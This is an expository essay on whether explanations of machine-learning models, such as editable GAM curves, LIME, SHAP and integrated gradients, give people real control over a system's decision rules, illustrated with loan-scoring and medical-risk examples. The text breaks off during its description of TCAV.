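# Explanation as a means of human control over AI decision rules: what it can and cannot deliver

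## The claim that understanding a system gives control over it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research into ways to let people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. One of the most common reasons its advocates give for wanting this understanding is control. They argue that if people can understand the rules a system uses to make decisions, they can find the rules they object to and change them. This is more or less true of ordinary computer programs, which probably explains much of the argument's appeal.

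### Written rules and learned rules

An operating principle, also called a decision rule when the system makes decisions, is a general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. People write some of these rules themselves. For example, a programmer automating a bank's personal loan decisions might write a line of code that refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income. The reason for a refusal is in the code, and a manager who thinks the limit is too strict can ask the programmer to raise it to 45. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, regards this kind of automation as inherently explicable. It is obscure only when a company chooses to hide the code.

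Now suppose the bank uses machine learning. It collects the records of 100,000 past loans, each with the borrower's details and whether they repaid, and runs a training program that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the records. The finished model scores each new application, and the bank lends to applicants who score 600 or above. In the years the records cover, a large employer closed in one district and many borrowers there fell behind. The model therefore takes 40 points off applications with that district's postcode. An applicant who lives there scores 580 and gets no loan, but she would score 620 with the same income, debts and repayment history and an address across the river.

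The deduction may be out of date, since the people who live there now may have good jobs. It may also be discriminatory. If most residents belong to one ethnic minority, the postcode works as a proxy for ethnicity. The model then marks the minority down, even though it is forbidden to use ethnicity and never receives it. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) lists zip code, hobbies and university attended as variables that can have this effect.

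Nobody wrote the postcode rule, so nobody can look it up the way the manager looked up the 40 per cent limit. In a small model, the deduction might still appear in a table of weights. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) already described deep neural networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. In such a network, the deduction has no entry of its own because many parameters produce it together, and its size can vary with the applicant's age or income.

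### Explanations and the people who want them

An explanation, in this field, is information from which a person can learn why a system produced an output or how it works in general. A developer can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its actual rules, such as a scorecard that lists "−40" beside the postcode. Or the developer can leave the model opaque and compute a post-hoc explanation after training, usually a simplified account of what the model seems to respond to. Unlike the scorecard, which shows the rule itself, a post-hoc explanation is a claim about the rule and may be wrong. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a definition on which an explanation must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. These demands can conflict, because people usually make a complicated thing comprehensible by leaving some of it out.

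Under one definition of explainable AI, a system is explainable to a particular audience when it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to them. An explanation that is clear to a data scientist may be useless to a borrower. Responsible AI is the wider practice of assigning responsibility for a system, documenting how it was built, testing it and overseeing it in use. Explainability is one part of this, alongside fairness, accountability and privacy. A bank could do a fair amount of responsible AI with an opaque model, for example by comparing approval rates between districts every month, without explaining a single loan refusal.

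*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists several groups who want explanations, including developers, who want to debug or improve a model; decision-makers such as the bank's loan officers, who need to know how far to trust it; and the people whose lives it affects, who may want to contest a decision or learn how to get a better one. It also warns that researchers designed many explanation methods mainly for developers, so their value to anyone else is uncertain. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors need formality and accountability, which may conflict with the simplicity that end-users look for. For example, a complete table of weights might satisfy the bank's auditor but be of no use to the refused applicant.

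Robbins argues that an explanation meant to provide control should go to the person who uses the system. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a lending specialist can. Robbins accepts that the applicant may need the explanation for other purposes, such as recourse. His argument is persuasive for debt ratios but harder to sustain for postcodes, because the applicant may know better than anyone at the bank that her district has changed.

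### Meaningful human control

The field's best-known definition included the idea of control from early on. David Gunning, who ran the XAI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who quote him, argue that understanding a system better can lead people to correct its deficiencies, including bias from the training data.

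The strongest form of the claim makes explanation a precondition of control. In *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (Télécom Paris, 2022), the doctoral researcher Joshua Brand argues that explanation lets people justify a course of action, that justification helps make them responsible for it, and that responsibility brings meaningful human control. Brand therefore calls explanation "a necessary input" to such control. Robbins reconstructs the same argument in order to reject a general requirement of explanation. In this reconstruction, a person who knows the system's reasons can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule its decision.

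Baum and colleagues use a hiring case to explain why responsibility should depend on explanation. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for believing it is not. He doesn't know that he is discriminating against April, and it would be unfair to blame him for something he was in no position to know. The result is a responsibility gap, a wrong for which no one can properly answer. If the system had given the reasons behind its recommendation, Herbert could have recognised the discrimination and refused to go along with it.

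The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it found wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They argue that human presence is not enough, because someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little.

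Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Responding means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different, an idea they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that sorts wolves from huskies correctly, but by detecting the snow that was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

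The loan model has the same defect. A model that tracked whether applicants will repay would approve those who will and refuse those who won't, wherever they live. The loan model, which uses postcodes, refuses some applicants from the district who would repay, and would have approved them at another address. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a probabilistic system to pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Occasional mistakes would therefore not make the model fail, but a systematic mistake about a whole district probably would.

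Tracking human reasons does not guarantee good conduct. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad ends. If the bank's directors wanted to exclude the district's residents, the model might track their reasons well.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. Suppose the bank's data scientists know about the 40 points but regard lending as the loan department's business, while the loan officers accept responsibility for every refusal but have never heard of the 40 points. Then nobody meets the condition, even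 if they are all conscientious.

Explanation can help with tracing by giving the loan officers the knowledge they lack. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the framework, by design, does not specify whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. With tracking, explanation can show people that the model responds to the wrong thing, but the model will keep doing so until somebody changes it.

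In a 2024 passage that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio himself calls explainability neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps. He seems to be right about necessity, at least for rules. The bank could discover the deduction by comparing approval rates for otherwise similar applicants from different districts, and remove it, without an explanation of any particular refusal. The problem with sufficiency is in the last step of Brand's argument. A loan officer who understands the 40-point deduction can choose whether to justify a refusal, and can fairly be blamed for it, but may still be unable to change the model.

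### Overriding a decision and changing a rule

That officer does have some control. She can read that the postcode took 40 points off this applicant's score, decide that it should not have, and grant the loan. But the next applicant from the same street loses the same 40 points. If 500 people from the district apply in a year, officers have to catch the deduction 500 times, whereas a developer who removes it from the model changes the outcome for all of them, including those who would never have complained. An airline pilot has similar control. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, the pilot defers by default to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilot can still override it for good reason, for example when the pilot of the other plane has obviously done so, but this leaves the system unchanged for the next flight.

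Much of the evidence on explanation concerns only overriding, where a person sees a recommendation with an explanation and chooses whether to follow it. The philosophical arguments often have the same scope, dealing with whether to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. Herbert, for example, has to decide what to do about April. Evidence that explanations improve such choices would be welcome, but it would not show that anyone can find and change the rule that produced the recommendations.

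Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, for example that this applicant lost 40 points because of their postcode. A global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, for example that applications from this postcode lose 40 points. Robbins uses similar terms, "subject-centric" and "model-centric", but model-centric explanations also cover such things as the training data, the tests for bias and the designers' intentions.

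Overriding a decision mainly requires a local explanation, while changing a rule requires a global one, and it is not safe to infer either from the other. A model that deducts 40 points from one applicant may deduct nothing from her neighbour. A global summary may also be wrong about individuals. If the model deducted 80 points from applicants under thirty and none from anyone older, and half the applicants were under thirty, the average deduction would be 40 points, even though no applicant lost that amount.

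### Five conditions

For an explanation to end in control over a rule, five conditions have to hold.

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model really does. This fails if a post-hoc explanation puts the refusal down to income when the postcode made the difference.
2. A person notices the rule. A loan officer with forty files to clear may read past the line about the postcode.
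3. The person judges the rule wrong. The officer may notice the deduction and take it for sound knowledge of local credit risk.
4. Someone can change the rule. The bank may have bought the model from a supplier that gives it no access to the inside.
5. Someone checks the change, and it lasts. The developers may delete the postcode, only for the retrained model to recover the same deduction from the branch where the applicant banks.

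Success at one stage cannot make up for failure at another. If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. The combined figure would probably be higher, because failures will tend to occur in the same cases. An unfaithful explanation makes the rule harder to notice, and a bank that takes complaints seriously may do well at several stages. Even then, the figure could not exceed 90%.

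Different people also tend to meet different conditions. The applicant may see that the rule is wrong, while a manager has the authority to order a change and a developer has the skill to make it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. They apply this to a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on a system's recommendations. The manager has the authority but, without engaging in the assessment, lacks the ability to use it. Once the bank's loan officer has understood the 40 points, she knows what is wrong with the rule but lacks the authority to change it, so she has to persuade someone else to do so.

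## Models whose rules can be read and edited directly

Interpretable models meet the first of the five conditions by construction, because people read the rule itself. Anyone with access to the model's file can also change the rule, so explanation should be most likely to give people control over models of this kind.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A scoring system is a short list of conditions, each worth a small whole number of points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with five conditions that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, as does being 18 to 24 on release, while being 40 or over subtracts a point. A table converts the total into a risk, which is 26.9% for a score of 0, 50% for 1 and 73.1% for 2. A 22-year-old whose only relevant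 history is two prior arrests scores 2, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0. A judge can check these scores in her head and see that age accounts for the whole difference.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the computer tries in order. The one Rudin prints first predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Someone who thinks that sex should not count might delete the condition "sex is male", but the first rule would then cover every woman aged 18 to 20 as well. Deleting the whole rule would leave some predictions unchanged. A 19-year-old man with four prior offences, for example, would fall under the third rule, which also predicts an arrest. Even with three rules, an editor has to work out which rule will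 apply to the affected people after a change.

A decision tree asks a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a prediction. Older algorithms build trees one question at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer ones look for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

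where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, computers can now find accurate trees of this sparse kind within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

### Generalized additive models

Points and thresholds are crude for quantities such as age, where risk may stay flat for decades, climb quickly and then level off. A generalized additive model (GAM) uses curves instead. Its form is

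g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the prediction, b0 is a baseline and x1 to xk are the features. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the total at each of its values. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which these contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds, and a total of s converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

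Suppose a hospital uses a GAM to estimate the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. The patient is 86, with a temperature above 41.5°C and a history of asthma. The table gives her score before and after someone sets the asthma curve to zero. The asthma figure is invented, but the others are close to those in a real model described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

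| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 |
| Total | −1.25 | −0.85 |
| Risk of death | 22% | 30% |

If the hospital admits patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more, the edit gets her admitted. It multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.5 for every patient with asthma, but the change in probability depends on the rest of the score. A patient under 50 with asthma and no other risk factors would go from about 5% to 8% and still be sent home.

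The model adds its terms together, so an editor can change the asthma curve without changing the age curve. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall. Their models also include a few terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a person can read as heat maps.

### The asthma rule

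The asthma figure in the table has a real history. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance.)

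Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably true. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

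The hospital could therefore use the records to predict which patients would die after the usual care, but it needed to know which would die without that care. If it had sent asthmatic patients home because their predicted risk was low, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made their risk low.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided not to use the neural networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

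Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on 14,199 of the project's patients. It had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The asthma pattern reappeared. The researchers read the other curves and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had not recognised either problem, which supports its caution about the neural networks.

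The model was wrong only for a particular use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited version correct for actuarial purposes. A health insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, and asthmatic patients die less often under that care.

### Editing the curves with GAM Changer

A programmer can easily change one weight, but the people who can recognise a bad medical rule are mostly physicians. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a browser program that lets people edit a GAM's curves directly. The user selects a stretch of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with the value at either end, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the stretch only rise or only fall. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve with no reversals, giving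 more weight to values that many patients share.

After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all the sample cases, for the cases in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. Overall accuracy alone can hide a noticeable effect on a small group, as happened with one edit to the pneumonia model. The curve for age fell steeply after 100, giving centenarians about the same risk as people 30 years younger. There were few patients of that age, and the physician feared depriving them of care, so the team levelled the curve. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000, but those two new false alarms were among just 28 patients affected by the edit. Another panel, which compares the affected patients with everyone else feature by feature, showed that they were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

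The program saves each edit as a snapshot with the time and a note of the reasons, as in version control. Users can return to any earlier snapshot, and they must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

In the fullest example, a physician on the team had trained a GAM to predict which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The training records covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model used seven measurements and 83 keywords from the patients' stated complaints. Its AUC was 0.865 on data not used in training. Its temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line.

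The same curve dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, so that some treatment came too late for the model to count it. The dip could make these children look healthier than they were, so the physician flattened it. The physician also removed several smaller dips above 104°F, commenting that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

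For breathing rate, medical knowledge was a reason to edit the risk curve less. The curve was roughly flat, with some fluctuations, from 8 to 28 breaths a minute above the normal rate for a child's age. The physician recognised this range as typical of children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The team therefore removed the fluctuations but kept the plateau, instead of replacing it with a tidier straight upward line.

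The physician's edit to blood pressure was based less on physiology and more on a preference for false alarms over missed cases of sepsis. The model predicted lower risk when systolic pressure was more than 15 points below normal for the child's age. Only 19 of 5,000 patients had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the risk score for these patients anyway.

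To see how the tool would work outside medicine, Wang and colleagues gave it to seven data scientists, four of them in finance, along with a model of loan repayment. All seven had built GAMs at work and had seen patterns in them that made no sense. Some had to remove such patterns because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and had been removing them by dropping features or retraining until the curves looked right. On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use, and all of them gave it a 7 for enjoyment.

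The participants disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people who have hardly ever borrowed may be less reliable borrowers. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one explaining that people should not get lower scores for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

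The work shows that people who know a subject can find faults in a readable model and correct them in an afternoon, with a record of their changes. It is weak evidence of how often people would spot such faults unaided, because the data scientists had a list of suggested edits. It also does not show that patients do better. The physicians who edited the models belonged to the research team, and a test on past records cannot show whether patients would benefit, because the records contain the same distortions that the edits are meant to remove. In 2022, the team expected a large hospital to adapt the edited sepsis model and planned to track its performance there.

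### Where direct editing falls short

Deleting one feature's curve leaves the curves of correlated features in place. Suppose the loan model had split its 40-point deduction into 25 points for the postcode and 15 for the applicant's bank branch. If a developer sets the postcode curve to zero, applicants from the district still lose 15 points. Retraining without the postcode could shift the other 25 points to the branch. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining would change the remaining curves in this way. In their pneumonia model, if an editor deleted the reduction in risk for asthma, a patient who also had chronic lung disease would still get the reduction for that condition. GAM Changer can show which features are correlated, but the user has to decide what to do about them.

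Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built a model predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was practically as accurate as boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Each term was as readable as the asthma curve, but reading them all at a minute each would take more than 65 hours. The researchers instead looked at three patients and, for each, the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. This is a sensible way to understand a prediction, but it is a local explanation, and it would miss a bad rule that was never among any patient's top six terms. Small models also vary in how easy they are to follow. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports an experiment with 340 participants in which weights helped more with one dataset and rules with another.

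The method also depends on features that mean something by themselves. A physician can judge a curve for temperature, but nobody can judge one for the brightness of the 5,000th pixel in an X-ray, because what that pixel shows depends on its neighbours. Text has the same problem, which the sepsis model avoided by reducing each child's complaint to the presence or absence of 83 keywords. This discards word order and most of the context. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* acknowledges that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. Rudin's earlier paper argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but these models don't have a short list of curves to edit.

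Finally, an edit can be a mistake. Setting the asthma curve to zero gives asthmatic patients an average risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe these patients face a much higher risk without hospital care. Hospitals using the repaired model may therefore still send some of them home. Raising uncertain scores is cautious for sepsis but could be harmful in prostate cancer screening, where Wang and colleagues consider false positives much riskier. Wang and colleagues also accept that their safeguards cannot stop someone from introducing a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating a model.

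### Rudin's case and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin thinks these difficulties are much smaller than those of opaque models, and that for high-stakes decisions developers should build a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would itself be a readable model with the same predictions, so nobody would need the opaque one. If the opaque model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where.

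She also argues that readable models become more accurate because people can correct them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms applied to a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The three-rule list described earlier uses only age, sex and prior offences, and has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. A simple model can still give outsiders no control if it is a trade secret. She suggests banning opaque models for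 certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The main dispute is over how often such a model exists. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. The pneumonia results support her view, as does some early evidence from lending. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac described a large but readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. He was replying to the statistician Leo Breiman, who considered this an exception, whereas Rudin's 2025 paper argues that such results are the norm.

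However, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report that four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917 across 13 real datasets, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. If the task were predicting loan defaults, and each model compared a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, the opaque models would correctly rate the defaulter as riskier in about 17 more pairs per thousand. They attribute the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that generalized additive models perform less well where complex interactions dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small.

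The gap seems real, but it may overstate how much performance is lost by making a model readable. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, whereas the 2015 pneumonia model had ten and people could still read it. On the other hand, 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, and a bank would use the best one for its own data, which could widen the gap.

Selbæk and Hammer also found that simple predictors built from post-hoc explanations could reach 0.895. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations performs well, but acknowledge that their measure does not cover auditability, recourse or contestability. This is a major limitation for control over rules, because redrawing a curve in a post-hoc explanation does not change the model it describes.

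A developer can't know in advance which kind of model will work best on a particular problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets. The methods ranked in a clear order at predicting quantities, with a type of GAM called an explainable boosting machine among the best. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't. Methods designed to produce very small models also took significantly longer to train. The bank would therefore have to try several methods and compare them with an opaque model. Rudin accepts that this takes effort and expertise, but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high.

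### Choosing among equally accurate models

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off is that a dataset often has many good models. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are almost as good as the best one:

R(ε) = all models f in the class F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

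L is the error, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is how much extra error people will tolerate. If the best loan model misjudges 20% of applicants and ε is half a percentage point, every model that misjudges at most 20.5% is in the set.

Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illness, divorce and luck, which no application form records. A complicated model fits some of these accidents in the training data and then does worse on new applicants, so the analyst has to use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Simple models can also often approximate complicated ones closely. If the set is large enough, it will probably contain a readable model, though noisy data does not guarantee one for every dataset. Rudin excludes problems such as recognising a chair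 in a photograph, where the right answer rarely depends on chance.

The effect gives people another way to control a rule. Instead of editing the postcode deduction, the bank could search the set for a model without one. The advantage is that training has already fitted the other features without the postcode, so the bank can see whether the model applies the deduction to the branch instead, and reject the model if it does.

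For most kinds of model, researchers cannot feasibly find every member of the set, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how they approximate it with a sample. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), they can list the whole set for some small, readable models, namely sparse decision trees, sparse GAMs and scoring systems. *VAR* (2025) describes visual tools, such as TimberTrek, for looking through the results.

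Someone still has to choose among models with the same overall accuracy, which may approve different applicants. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) observes that equally accurate GAMs can have very different curves, and that there is little research on which one to show users. The choice is also limited to models that fit the records. In the pneumonia data, leaving out asthma might reduce accuracy so little that the set includes models without it. But the doctors believed that asthma raises the risk for untreated patients, and a model with that rule would contradict the records. Such a model would be less likely to be in the set the more asthmatic patients the hospital had treated successfully.

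## Explanations computed for opaque models, and where they misstate the model

A bank may keep an opaque model because it is more accurate than any readable one, or because a supplier built it. Anyone who wants to find the postcode deduction in such a model has to use post-hoc methods or experiment with its outputs. Each method suits a different question about the model, and people often mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

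### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour in similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's outputs (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

To explain how a classifier labels a newsgroup post, for example, LIME makes several thousand copies of the post, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for the word weights that minimise

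Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The sum covers all the copies z. f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, g(z) is the total weight of the words left in it, and π(z) makes a copy count more the closer it is to the original. The user limits how many words can have a weight, perhaps to ten, so the explanation is a short list of words that push the classifier towards or away from its answer. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

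Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data, so a developer might well have trusted it. But the words listed in the explanation for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word was a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Removing the message headers would not have been enough, because the classifier also relied on the names of people who posted often.

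LIME can only detect the influence of features that it varies in its altered copies of the input. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal this, because the tone covers the whole picture. LIME's weighted sum may also fit the model badly if the model's behaviour changes sharply among similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Because LIME samples its copies at random, two runs on the same prediction can produce different lists of features. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

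### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the calculation from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players. The players join one at a time, each gets credit for what the team gains on their arrival, and the final share is the average over every possible order of joining. In SHAP the features are the players. A feature joins when the program fixes it at the applicant's value, while the features still outside vary as they do in the training data. For feature i the result is

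φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are included.

With two features the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an opaque loan model uses only the applicant's debts and whether they live in the district, and gives these scores:

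| | In the district | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 660 | 660 |
| High debts | 580 | 620 |

The model subtracts 40 points for the postcode only if the applicant has high debts. Half of past applicants had high debts and half lived in the district, independently of each other, so the average score was 630. An applicant with high debts who lives in the district scores 580 and misses the threshold of 600.

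If the postcode joins first, the average falls from 630 to 620, and her debts then bring it down to 580. The postcode takes 10 points and the debts take 40. If the debts join first, they take 30 points, and the postcode takes the other 20. Averaging the two orders gives

- postcode: (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15
- debts: (−40 − 30) / 2 = −35

These add up, since 630 − 15 − 35 = 580. At another address the applicant would score 620 and get the loan, but a loan officer who reads "postcode: −15" may think she would score 595 and still be refused. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and half of the applicants in that average live in the district, so the average already includes part of the deduction.

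The attribution also depends on who is in the comparison group. If 90% of the applicants in it lived in the district, the same calculation would attribute −3 to the postcode. A bank could get this figure by comparing applicants with the customers of one local branch, without changing the model or intending to hide anything.

Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties, a result that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates in detail. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or increases regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

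Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added because each one doubles the number of sets of features, which exceeds a billion with 30. Programs therefore work from a sample and often assume that the features are independent. As a result, they may score unlikely applicants, such as someone who lives in the district but banks at the other end of the country.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

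A gradient measures how fast the output would change if a given input changed slightly. Calculating it requires access to the network's internal workings as well as its outputs. For a photograph, the result is a saliency map, an image in which the pixels with the largest scores stand out.

The slope at one point can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if an applicant's income were well above what the bank requires, it would get no credit for her approval.

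Their remedy, integrated gradients, uses a baseline x′ that represents the absence of the input, such as a black image. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies by the distance travelled:

attribution of feature i = (xi − x′i) × average slope with respect to xi

In the example, as x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the average. The choice of baseline also matters here. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the photograph gets zero attribution because its distance from the baseline is zero, even if the network used a black patch to recognise the object.

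### Concepts and training records

People are more likely to object to a model's use of a concept than to its use of a single pixel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for measuring whether a network responds to a concept that the user chooses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a network that classifies people in photographs as doctors, where the user might want to know whether the concept "woman" affects the result.

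The user collects pictures of the concept, for example 30 pictures of stripes from a search engine, and some random pictures. The program runs the network on all of them and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of the network's layers produces. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents "more striped". For each picture of a zebra, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the step raises that score.

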